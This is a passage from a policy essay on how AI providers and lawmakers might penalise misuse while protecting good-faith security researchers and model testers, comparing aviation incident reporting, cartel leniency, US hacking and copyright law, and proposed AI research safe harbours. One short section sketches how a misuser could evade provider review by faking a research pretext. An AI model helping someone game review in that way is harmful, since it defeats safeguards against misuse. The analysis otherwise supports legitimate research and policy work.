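The left side is the saving from the lower chance of liability when a person cuts back slightly. The right side is the part of the extra harm that the person can expect not to pay for.

An invented example shows both effects. Suppose that security tests run from step 0, which is harmless, to step 8, which is reckless, and that a ban is a loss of 40. A cautious user gains 4 from each step and an eager one gains 12. If both know that the line is at step 5 and that crossing it means a ban, both stop there. Now suppose they know only that the line is equally likely to be anywhere between steps 3 and 7. Each step past 3, up to step 7, adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a ban, which is an expected loss of 10. The cautious user therefore stops at 3. The eager user goes to 8, because the net gain there is 56 even with a certain ban,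 against 36 for stopping at 3. The vague standard encourages the eager user to be reckless, and the provider loses useful work that the cautious user would otherwise have done.

Part of the problem is that a ban punishes a small overstep as severely as a large one. Calfee and Craswell find that the incentive to be overly cautious disappears when offenders pay only for the harm beyond the legal limit, so that the penalty starts at zero and grows. If the penalty were 20 for each step past the line, the cautious user in the example would stop at 3.8 and the eager one at 5.4, both much closer to 5. Short suspensions for minor breaches and longer ones for serious breaches would have roughly this effect.

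The harm from vague rules also depends on how the authority chooses its cases. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) reports that more legal or factual uncertainty harms firms when larger departures from the law are more likely to bring enforcement. AI providers probably enforce their rules this way, since a flagrant request is easier to spot than a borderline one.

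Attackers can game both bright-line rules and vague standards. An attacker who reads the bright-line rule about signed lists can rent a server, install the same software as his target and truthfully sign for it as the owner. The exploit he develops there will work elsewhere. Under a vague standard, a reviewer can ask why he wanted the exploit, but he can prepare an answer, such as a half-written research paper or a disclosure email he never means to send. The provider can also abuse a vague standard by deciding, after bad publicity, that a researcher who embarrassed it wasn't acting in good faith.

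In the model, a bright line makes the promise more reliable but lets more misuse through. If the careless provider honours a bright-line rule 90% of the time and half of all misuse satisfies it, penalties between 242 and 1,000 work. If it instead honours a vague standard 30% of the time and a tenth of misuse satisfies it, the range is only about 137 to 143, too narrow to aim for in practice. The rule looks much better if the provider can impose a penalty of at least 242 on misusers. If it can't, a more reliable standard may be better. When reviewers honour the standard 70% of the time, penalties from 143 to 333 work. Consistent review therefore seems to matter more than the choice between a rule and a standard.

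### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that everyone is indifferent to risk. Good-faith users are probably more cautious than that, and Calfee and Craswell show that caution strengthens the incentive to hold back. Offenders may instead like taking risks. Becker showed that they must if the likelihood of punishment deters them more than its severity, as people with experience of the courts commonly believe. If defenders feel a possible ban twice as strongly as the model assumes and attackers half as strongly, then with accurate flags the smallest penalty that deters attackers rises from 133 to 267, while the largest that defenders will tolerate falls from 500 to 250. No penalty then satisfies both limits. This is a serious objection to relying on rare, severe penalties, and it weakens the case for pairing them with stronger proof.

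The probabilities also change over time. Attackers learn what sets off the flags and tell one another. *Probabilistic Compliance* describes a similar process in law, where the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. It suggests that a regulator can respond either by clarifying the law or by repeating that it remains ambiguous. Good-faith users learn too, often from other people's complaints. They act on the error rate they imagine, which may be far from the true one.

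Rival models change the gains, because a defender who leaves loses only the advantage this provider's model has over her next-best tool. If a competitor would give her 8 of the 10, she loses only 2, and with accurate flags she will leave once the penalty passes 100. If misusers can't use the competitor, deterring them still takes a penalty of 133, so no penalty deters them without driving her away. If they can, a small penalty may drive them off this provider's system, but they will then do the same harm with another model.

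The model also ends when the provider imposes the penalty. In it, users cannot report their own mistakes in return for lighter treatment, the way pilots and cartel members can.

Some misuse is too valuable to the misuser for any account penalty to deter. An attacker who expects to gain 400 from one break-in would need to face a penalty of at least 1,333, even with accurate flags, but good-faith users leave when the penalty reaches 500. Prosecution could add to the attacker's potential losses if someone can identify him and he lives within reach of the courts. Otherwise, he won't mind losing an account he has finished with, so the provider has to stop him beforehand by refusing the request or withholding the capability.

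## Immunity for reporting in aviation and in cartel enforcement

An American pilot who accidentally strays from an assigned altitude can often avoid a penalty by reporting the mistake to NASA within ten days. A company that has secretly fixed prices with its rivals can avoid prosecution by being the first to confess. Both regimes have combined immunity with real penalties for decades, so we can study how they work in practice as well as in theory.

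These immunity schemes protect people who report, not people who use a system, which limits the comparison considerably. A defender who asks an AI model for an exploit to use in an authorised test has nothing to confess, and reporting immunity would not stop a classifier from flagging her. The comparison is closer for a researcher who has bypassed a model's safeguards and wants to tell the provider, or for a tester whose automated tools have accidentally reached a server outside the agreed scope.

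### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

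The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. NASA took over the handling of reports in April 1976, under the name Aviation Safety Reporting System. It works as follows:

1. Anyone who makes or sees a mistake can send NASA a report. A detachable strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA screens the report. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, it goes to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and to the FAA. In both cases the name stays on.
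3. Analysts look for urgent hazards in the remaining reports and may telephone the reporter for details. They send warnings, without names, to whoever can fix the problem.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. It removes other identifying details from the report and eventually destroys the original.
5. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it investigates as usual. The pilot can then produce the strip as proof that she reported in time.

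Reynard, who directed the system when he wrote *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Use immunity means the FAA can't use the report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against anyone. A federal regulation guarantees this, except for information about crimes and accidents. Transactional immunity protects the person who reported from the penalty, even when the evidence comes from elsewhere. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

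The transactional kind has stricter conditions. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current policy, the agency will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate if

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
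- the person can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The last few words of the deadline matter to pilots who don't notice their own mistakes. The pilots' association AOPA describes airmen who first heard of a problem when an inspector called several weeks after the flight. Under the older wording they had already missed the deadline, although many officials granted them immunity anyway.

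The FAA may still make a formal finding of violation. A pilot who uses the waiver therefore keeps her certificate but probably can't use the waiver again for five years.

### Why the reports go to NASA

The FAA's own programme offered a limited waiver of discipline in 1975, but few people reported. Pilots' groups didn't trust the agency, partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, and treats this as confirmation that immunity was critical. But both versions offered immunity, so the rise seems to be better evidence for the value of an independent recipient. The main aviation organisations also agreed at the same time to recommend the system to their members, which may explain part of the rise.

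An older scheme is better evidence that immunity encourages reporting. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA collected reports of near misses between aircraft, and at first it offered immunity for reporting. After about a year it revoked the immunity, the number of reports fell sharply, and the agency ended the scheme because it was receiving too few reports to be useful.

NASA's independence is limited because the FAA pays for the system, so NASA, like an outside adjudicator, may depend on the party it is meant to check. But NASA has no power to punish or to grant a waiver, and the FAA still decides whether a pilot meets the conditions. NASA protects the reporter by withholding her name from the FAA, which requires much less of NASA than overruling the FAA would. NASA also bars the system's analysts and managers from continuing employment with the FAA or an airline. According to the FAA, confidentiality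 has never been breached under NASA's management.

### Immunity and enforcement in 1979

The original waiver was broader than today's because one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, whoever filed it. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver and keep only the anonymity. He said the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency had completed 324. At least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

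John Burton, the congressman who chaired the responsible subcommittee, examined the blocked cases. He found that about 28% had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within 45 days whether a report existed, and that another 40% involved deficiencies in the FAA's equipment or procedures. A separate check of about 3,300 FAA queries from 1978 found a matching report in only 175. In 21 of those, the waiver didn't cover the violation, but Eisenbraun reports that FAA staff apparently held back from enforcement because they didn't know the rules. These errors favoured the offenders and make the immunity look more harmful to enforcement than its terms required.

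The two sides compromised. The waiver now covered only the person who reported, who had to prove they had done so and have no earlier violation since the programme began, a period later limited to five years. The FAA could also finish its investigations and record what it found. Reynard thought that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. That is the judgement of someone who ran the system, but the narrower waiver has lasted.

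### What the reports can't prove

The system took in about 400 reports a month at first. In 2023 it received 8,841 a month, or 106,087 in all, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and the running total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026. This shows that people in aviation are willing to report under these terms, but it is unclear how much of the increase is due to immunity, because online filing and automatic transfers from airlines' own reporting programmes have also made reporting easier. The number of reports also depends on air traffic, and fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

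Individual reports have led to safety fixes. Eisenbraun describes a pilot who was approaching Las Vegas at night when air traffic control cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet. He had to ask at least three times before the controller told him that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA alerted it to the pattern.

It is much harder to say whether the system has made flying safer overall. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable", and Reynard points out that nobody can document an event that didn't happen. Nobody routinely verifies the reports, and under 20% of them enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The FAA also warns that some people report mainly to reduce their own culpability, that many incidents go unreported, and that researchers should not generally use the data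 to measure trends. A rise in reports about a runway could mean that it has become more dangerous or that more pilots know about the reporting form.

### Why a lower penalty for reporting need not weaken deterrence

Bond worried that people who can avoid a penalty by reporting will take less care. Kaplow and the economist Steven Shavell gave a general answer in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). The authority can offer offenders who report themselves a fixed penalty just below the one they would face on average if they stayed silent.

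Suppose the fine is 100 and the chance of getting caught is 20%, so an offender who stays silent pays 20 on average. If the authority charges 19 to anyone who reports, offenders will report, and the expected penalty for offending falls only from 20 to 19. The only people who would now offend but otherwise would not are those who would gain between 19 and 20 from the offence.

Kaplow and Shavell found two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to track down people who report themselves, and people who dislike risk can pay a fixed amount instead of risking a larger fine. But the authority must keep looking for those who don't report. If the chance of getting caught fell to 10%, the expected fine for staying silent would be only 10, and nobody would pay 19 to report.

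The argument supports a reduced penalty for those who report, not complete forgiveness. If reporting offenders faced no penalty in this example, everyone who stood to gain from the offence would commit it and then report. The FAA avoids this by leaving the finding of violation in place, which is a small penalty, and by excluding deliberate acts from its waiver, so a pilot can't plan a violation and lawfully rely on the waiver. The waiver probably still weakens the incentive to take care somewhat, although pilots have other strong reasons to avoid a crash.

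### Leniency for the first cartel member to confess

A cartel is a group of competing firms that secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Unlike most of the pilots who report to NASA, its members know they are breaking the law. The US Department of Justice nevertheless offers one of them complete immunity from criminal charges.

The Department of Justice's first leniency policy, from 1978, left the decision largely to prosecutors and attracted few applicants. The Department replaced it in 1993 with the *Corporate Leniency Policy*, since superseded, under which a company that came forward before an investigation "will be granted" leniency if it met six conditions. The new policy also made leniency possible for companies that confessed after an investigation had begun, and it extended protection to employees who cooperated. Scott Hammond, a senior official in the Department's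 Antitrust Division, said in *Cornerstones of an Effective Leniency Program* (2004) that applications had risen from roughly one a year to more than one a month.

The Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement* (2022) contains the current rules. The main route, Type A, is available only if the Division has not yet opened an investigation or heard about the cartel from anyone else. The company has to report promptly after discovering the offence, confess fully, cooperate throughout, and use its best efforts to compensate victims and improve its compliance programme. It must not have forced another firm to take part or been the clear leader or originator of the cartel. Employees who cooperate also escape charges.

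Type B applies when a company can't meet the Type A conditions, for example because an investigation is already under way. The company must be the first to qualify, and the Division must not yet have evidence likely to convict it, which the Division judges in its "sole discretion". The company's employees are not guaranteed protection. Individuals can also apply on their own before an investigation begins, which gives executives a reason to report before their company does.

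An applicant can reserve its place with a marker, which confirms that it is first in line, while its lawyers gather evidence. No other applicant can obtain a marker for the same conspiracy in the meantime. According to the Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy*, the Division judges each application under the policy in force when it granted the marker, so it can't tighten the conditions on a company that has already come forward.

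The US Justice Department tightened its leniency terms for later applicants. According to JD Supra, from 1993 until April 2022 a company had to end its part in the cartel promptly, and under the new policy it must report promptly. The change denies leniency to companies that stop colluding and then wait to see whether anyone notices. But "promptly" is vaguer than the FAA's ten-day deadline, and a company whose lawyers take months over an internal inquiry may not know whether it still qualifies.

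The older condition led to a dispute in 2004, when the Division withdrew conditional leniency from Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company, alleging that it had kept colluding after discovering the cartel. An appeals court would not block an indictment in advance, so the company could enforce the promise only after prosecutors had charged it. In 2007, more than three years after the Division withdrew leniency, a federal judge found that the company had kept the agreement and dismissed the charges.

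### Does leniency make cartels cheaper?

Immunity can also encourage firms to collude, because each expects to pay less if the authority investigates. In Massimo Motta and Michele Polo's model (*Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, 2003), reduced fines have this effect but also make enforcement more effective. They concluded that leniency is still worthwhile when the authority has limited resources.

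The usual reply is that only one cartel member gets immunity. Suppose three firms each face a fine of 90, and the authority has a 10% chance of finding the cartel without help. Each firm's expected fine is 9. If all three expect somebody to confess, and each is equally likely to be first, the expected fine rises to two thirds of 90, or 60. Immunity for one firm therefore makes the cartel much riskier for the group. This works only if the firms distrust one another. Three firms that trust one another completely still face an expected fine of only 9, and a firm that is sure of being first expects to pay nothing.

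Nathan Miller tried to measure the overall effect of leniency in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so a rise in discoveries after a reform could mean that the authority has become better at finding cartels or that there are more to find. Miller's model distinguishes detection from deterrence by how discoveries change over time. Better detection causes an immediate jump in discoveries. If the reform also discourages new cartels, fewer remain hidden and discoveries later fall below their original level.

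For example, if 100 cartels are hidden and the authority finds 10% of them a year, it finds ten. If the detection rate were 62% higher, it would find about 16 in the first year. Once fewer than about 62 cartels were left, it would find fewer than ten a year, even though each one would be more likely to be caught.

Miller applied the model to all the cartel indictments and similar charges the Department brought over a 20-year span around the 1993 reform. Discoveries rose and then fell, as the model predicted. He estimated that leniency raised the rate of detection by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%. These estimates rest on a single reform in one country, with no comparable group of unaffected firms. Penalties for cartels were also becoming more severe in the 1990s, which could account for some of the fall. The study is probably good evidence that leniency helped, but much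 weaker evidence of the size of the effect.

Laboratory experiments can vary the rules one at a time. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues had pairs of players act as competing firms over repeated rounds. The players could form a cartel by agreeing on prices, and could report it afterwards. The cartel had a 10% chance of discovery each round, with a fine of 200 points. In one version, a player who reported still paid the fine, while in another, a player who reported alone paid nothing.

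Without leniency, fines reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed, because players used costly reports to punish partners who undercut them. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable, which gives the objection some support.

A later experiment by the same group, *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), separated the effect of the fine's size from that of the chance of getting caught. With leniency, high fines strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of finding one by itself. Fear that a partner would report them was the main deterrent for players. High fines and immunity reinforced each other because a larger fine gave every player more reason to report first. This is the reverse of the assurance dilemma, but it depends on offenders having partners. Someone misusing an AI model alone has no partner who might report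 them, so the Kaplow and Shavell discount is a better guide for that case, and it has to stop short of full immunity.

### Recipients, conditions and exclusions

Only the aviation scheme has an independent body to receive reports. A cartel member confesses directly to the prosecutors who could charge it, and must identify itself even to obtain a marker. It can take that risk because it has lawyers and a written agreement, and can turn to a court, as Stolt-Nielsen did. A lone researcher's position is more like the pilot's. An outside body could take her report of a weakness in a model, pass it on without her name and give her a dated receipt. But the provider could identify her within minutes by searching its logs for the prompts she described, so it would also have to promise, as the FAA does, not to use information derived from the report against her.

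Both regimes publish fixed conditions for immunity, and applicants can rely most on the conditions they can check themselves. A pilot knows the date on her strip and a company knows whether it holds the marker, but neither can be as sure how an official will interpret "inadvertent" or "promptly".

The aviation and cartel rules have different exclusions because they cover different kinds of offence. The aviation rule excludes deliberate acts and recent violators. Cartel leniency can't exclude deliberate acts, since every cartel is deliberate, so it excludes firms that coerced others or clearly led the cartel. It has no general bar on repeat offenders, although the Division considers a Type B applicant's criminal history. The aviation rule would better suit an AI provider that wanted to hear about honest mistakes, while the cartel rule might be more useful to one trying to break up a group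 that traded stolen accounts.

The FAA's exclusion of accidents is harder to copy. A pilot who makes an inadvertent mistake keeps her immunity if she lands safely but loses it if she crashes. The rule has a clear purpose, since investigators need to know who was involved in a crash. But a security tester can't always tell beforehand whether a small error will crash a client's server. Under a similar rule, she would lose her protection exactly when she had most to fear from reporting.

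## Legal protections for good-faith security researchers

Security researchers often look for flaws in systems whose owners never hired them. Suppose a researcher suspects that changing one digit in a clinic's web address will open another patient's records. She has to try it to find out, and doing so may break the law, even if she reports the flaw the same afternoon.

In the United States, the law at issue is usually the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose first version Congress passed in 1984. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a primer for Congress, describes seven kinds of conduct that the modern Act prohibits. Some are plainly malicious, such as extortion and trafficking in passwords, but another is obtaining certain types of information from a computer without authorisation, even if the aim is to fix the computer. The Act also allows civil suits, so a researcher may face a lawsuit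 from the computer's owner as well as a prosecution.

### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022, the Justice Department promised for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research. The promise is an instruction to federal prosecutors in *9-48.000*, a chapter of their handbook. The chapter was still there in May 2026, with the same charging rules. But the Department can replace the policy without asking Congress or a court, as it did when it replaced its 2014 policy with this one.

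Three phrases in the policy's definition of good-faith research matter most:

- "Solely". Read strictly, the demand that a researcher access the computer only to find or fix a flaw could exclude someone who also hopes for a fee or a conference talk.
- "Designed to avoid any harm". This concerns the researcher's plan more than the outcome, so a careful tester who accidentally crashes a server may still qualify. A pilot who has an accident loses the FAA's waiver however careful she was.
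- "Primarily". Her findings have to serve mainly security or safety, which leaves room for some personal benefit. The definition also doesn't expressly require her to tell the owner about the flaw.

The policy's one example of bad faith is looking for security holes in order to extort the owners. Demanding money in return for silence is clearly bad faith, but it is less clear what happens to someone who politely asks a company whether it pays for reports. Foley & Lardner's *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace*, a law firm's note to clients, identifies a grey area where a business has no reward programme for reported flaws.

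Prosecutors should decline a case if "available evidence shows" that the defendant intended and carried out good-faith research, so ambiguous evidence doesn't oblige them to drop it. The instruction is also the last of eight factors, some of which may favour prosecution. One is the need for deterrence, which the Department considers greater when the activity is a new area of crime or uses a novel technique. A researcher testing a new kind of attack on an AI agent could well fit that description. The instruction to decline is much more definite than the other factors, so it should usually outweigh them, but researchers can't be certain that it will.

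Prosecutors must also consult the Department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act. They must tell the Deputy Attorney General's office before going against a written recommendation from those specialists. These requirements may protect researchers more than the definition does, because a specialist is more likely to recognise ordinary research.

The policy's treatment of terms of service may be its most useful part for users of AI models. Prosecutors will not charge someone with exceeding her authorised access merely because she broke the terms of a web service that is open to the public. An academic who breaks OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing, using only her own account, should therefore not face a federal hacking charge for that breach alone. But if the company withdraws permission in an unambiguous written notice, the Department will consider her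 unauthorised once she has received and understood it. A ban notice might well count. If she then opened a second account to finish her study, she might be committing a crime as well as breaching a contract, and she would have to rely much more on the good-faith instruction.

### People whom the policy does not bind

State prosecutors and private plaintiffs can ignore the policy, because it has no effect on state hacking laws or on civil liability under the Act, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. Krebs on Security, a news site about computer crime, reported that legal experts had told researchers they could not use the policy as a defence in court. The chapter itself ends with a disclaimer that it creates no right enforceable against the United States. Researchers have only a public description of how prosecutors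 intend to behave, whereas Stolt-Nielsen, the shipping company that lost its leniency in 2004, had a written agreement that a judge could hold the government to.

The policy may not have changed that behaviour much. When the Department of Justice announced it, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said the Department had never wanted to prosecute such research. If so, the policy's main effect was to make an existing restraint public, which still helps people who could not have known about it.

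A White House memorandum issued in August 2026 has a similar gap. It lets vetted companies attack foreign cybercriminals under government supervision. According to Mondaq's *License To Hack?* (2026), it purports to give them immunity from federal prosecution but does not shield them from civil suits over collateral damage. Officials from two departments must approve each operation in writing, so a company knows before it acts that the government has agreed. The charging policy gives a researcher no such certainty. But a company may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which few independent researchers could afford, and can forfeit it if it breaks the rules.

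### Section 1201 and the 2024 decision on AI research

Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally prohibits circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so a researcher who breaks a digital lock to inspect a device's code may violate section 1201 even if she owns the device and never copies anything for sale.

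Every three years the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions from the ban, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) explained in its October 2024 final rule that the Register recommends an exemption only if a preponderance of the evidence supports it. Petitioners therefore have to show that the ban more likely than not harms, or will harm, lawful uses of a class of works. Exemptions expire after three years, but renewal seems to be the norm. In 2024 the Office renewed all but one of the existing exemptions, according to the National Law Review.

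One exemption covers good-faith security research on devices the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on systems whose owner has authorised the work. The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith research from the Register's 2021 recommendation on exemptions but left out the requirement of ownership or authorisation. Its policy is therefore broader in this respect, which matters because research without the owner's consent is what creates legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

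In the 2024 proceeding, petitioners asked for a new exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* describes this research as including the study of harmful or undesirable outputs from generative AI, such as biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing content. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that AI trustworthiness was important but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice.

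Perlmutter reasoned that the petitioners' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201, so an exemption "would not ameliorate their concerns", according to the rule as quoted in Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. She thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, had made a different recommendation. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office stressed that the Office was taking no position on the merits of the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

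Perlmutter's reasoning seems right within its scope. The petitioners sought a legal safe harbour, but a copyright exemption would not prevent an AI company from stopping their research by closing their accounts. They needed a technical safe harbour against such closures at least as much. Her decision didn't make their research unlawful, but it left them without the legal reassurance they wanted or any protection for their accounts.

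The charging policy fills only part of the gap, because it covers research into a "security flaw or vulnerability". That clearly includes a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal another customer's data, but probably not a test of whether the chatbot gives women worse financial advice than men. Someone running that test may have to rely on a promise from the company. HackerOne's framework encourages companies to make such promises voluntarily, according to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026).

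### Defences written into statute

A statutory defence protects researchers more firmly than a prosecutor's charging policy, because it binds the court and a new attorney general can't withdraw it. However, a researcher may have to go through an arrest, a charge and a trial before she can use the defence, while a prosecutor who follows a charging policy spares her all of that. A clear defence should also discourage prosecutors from bringing cases they expect to lose, so researchers would benefit most from having both the defence and the policy.

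The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for a defence in British law, names eight places that already have legal protections for security professionals: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Malta, Portugal and the United States. The protections are less alike than they look in the list, since the American one is largely the charging policy.

In 2025 Portugal's government published Decreto-Lei 125/2025, which implements an EU cybersecurity directive and changes the country's criminal law on cybercrime. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), the law accepts that researchers may sometimes work without explicit permission or go further than they meant to. They escape punishment if they act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately and avoid harmful methods such as installing malware or flooding a site with traffic. They must also respect the integrity of any data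 they come across and delete it within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed.

In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 still makes unauthorised access an offence, and the government has been reviewing it since 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who spot and share vulnerabilities (CyberUp Campaign, *Latest News*). The opposition wanted a firmer commitment, and in a committee debate in February 2026 its spokesman Ben Spencer proposed a clause that would force ministers to review the need for a defence within 12 months (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The King's Speech of 13 May then included reform of the Act in a planned National Security Bill (Computer Weekly, *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*).

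The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a narrow plan. Its details come from unnamed people briefed by officials, and they may have changed since, because the Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

| | US charging policy | Portuguese law | UK plan, as reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can benefit | Anyone whose research fits the definition | Ethical hackers and professionals acting in good faith | British nationals with a particular accreditation, about 300 people |
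| What they may do | Test, investigate or correct a security flaw | Look for vulnerabilities, sometimes without permission | Scan systems connected to the internet |
| Main conditions | Plan to avoid harm; use findings primarily for security | Report at once; use no harmful methods; delete data | Do the work in person; stop on finding a flaw |
| Who applies it | Federal prosecutors | Criminal justice authorities | The courts |

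The British plan would require researchers to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, without checking whether it was real or how serious it was, although owners routinely ask for proof before they act. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, objected that tying protection to certifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The 300 accredited people make up about 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 in the British security sector. So even if the defence never helped an offender, it would do very little to lower an ordinary researcher's risk of punishment relative to an offender's.

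### Does the law make researchers hold back?

Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, told Computer Weekly that police came to his door after wrongly connecting his research with WannaCry, the global ransomware attack of 2017. He said reform would let him look at things in more detail instead of worrying that he might breach something. Another researcher told The Record that they had raised concerns with a senior police officer after entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry because prosecutors would take the public interest into account. Industry groups replied that a firm can't get insurance or instruct its staff based on such a remark.

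These accounts come from people who want the law to change, and they can't show how much research never happens. But they make it plausible that a statute would affect behaviour in ways that informal restraint doesn't, because insurers and employers need written rules.

Industry bodies also say that some British firms send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. If this is common, the effect of a new defence is harder to measure, because reports of vulnerabilities might rise in the country that adopted it only because researchers had moved their work there, while the total stayed the same. A convincing study would have to count reports in neighbouring countries too. The fall in reports after the FAA withdrew immunity from its near-miss scheme is clearer evidence of how legal protection affects reporting, though only for aviation.

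### Offenders who claim to be researchers

Foley & Lardner warned in 2022 that the American policy might encourage attackers to pose as genuine researchers. British officials reportedly worry that a broad defence might do the same. Industry representatives answer that no country with more permissive rules has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. This is mildly reassuring, but a government might not know, or might not announce, that offenders had escaped prosecution this way.

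It is better to judge a safe harbour's conditions by what an offender would have to do to meet them. Good intentions are easy to claim, but other conditions are harder to fake because meeting them removes what the offender stood to gain. Reporting the flaw at once limits how long the offender can exploit it, deleting the data leaves nothing to sell, and obeying a ban on malware rules out installing a way back in. An intruder who meets all these conditions has caused little more harm than a researcher would have.

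Some of the conditions are easier for an investigator to check than others. Reports are dated, so a suspect who has known about a flaw for three weeks without telling anyone will struggle to use the defence. Malware leaves traces on the victim's system. Deletion is much harder to prove because the suspect may have kept a copy, though the defence fails if the data later turns up for sale.

This screening works poorly on an offender caught early. Before he steals anything, he has done much the same things as a researcher who hasn't yet written her report. The British plan would protect scanning, the stage when the two look most alike. But scanning also does the least harm, and a prosecutor who accepts a false story at that stage can still bring other charges, such as wire fraud in the United States, if the person later steals data or demands money.

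Screening users by accreditation would keep out most criminals, but also academics, hobbyists and the independent researchers who report flaws for rewards. It would not stop an accredited professional who turned to crime.

Under the American policy, nobody formally has to prove good faith, because the prosecutor judges the available evidence before any trial. A researcher who kept notes of her plan and copies of her report gives the prosecutor evidence of good faith to consider. If the case goes to court, the government has to prove that she knew the facts that made her access unauthorised, but good faith is not a defence.

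A statutory defence can shift the burden of proof to the defendant. Proposed amendments to the Computer Misuse Act would normally do so, because they would make it a defence "to prove" that the defendant's actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified in the public interest. Impostors would find this defence harder to use because they would need evidence of their own. But it also favours researchers at large firms, who have lawyers and written procedures, over a student who has kept poor records.

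### When an AI agent does the probing

These rules assume that a person carries out the test. Security teams increasingly let AI agents search for vulnerabilities by themselves, and the British plan's requirement to test in person doesn't address this. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in summer 2026 that when an AI agent reaches a computer, a person does the "accessing" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt points out that the hard part is deciding which person. It could be the user who set the task or the company that runs the agent.

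Suppose a tester's agent moves from her client's server to a stranger's. The charging policy rules out a charge of access without authorisation unless the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. If the tester did not know the agent had left her client's server, she would have a good argument against a federal charge. That argument would be much weaker if she had seen the connection in the logs and let the agent continue.

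## Safe harbours for people who test AI models

People who test how a chatbot behaves usually have less to fear from prosecutors than from the company that runs it, which can close their accounts. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors asked AI companies to promise not to sue these researchers or shut them out. The accompanying open letter drew more than 350 signatures (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, 2024).

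### Two promises and the duties attached to them

Both promises would cover research into any flaw in a model, including output that the company's usage policy forbids, such as hate speech or instructions for a weapon. The legal safe harbour commits a company to four things:

- It will not sue, or threaten to sue, a researcher who follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, the rules it sets for outsiders who look for flaws.
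- It will treat her work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and make no claim under section 1201.
- It will waive any of its terms that forbid the research, but for that research only.
- If somebody else sues her, it will make known that she acted in good faith.

A company can't waive criminal liability. In some places, knowingly getting an image generator to produce certain pictures is a crime whatever the reason, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbours for testing whether models can produce them.

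The technical safe harbour is weaker than the legal one, because the company would promise only "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith researchers' accounts, whereas the legal promise uses the words "will not". The company would also agree not to limit research merely because the results might harm the company, to offer a transparent appeal, and to reinstate accounts it had penalised for good-faith work.

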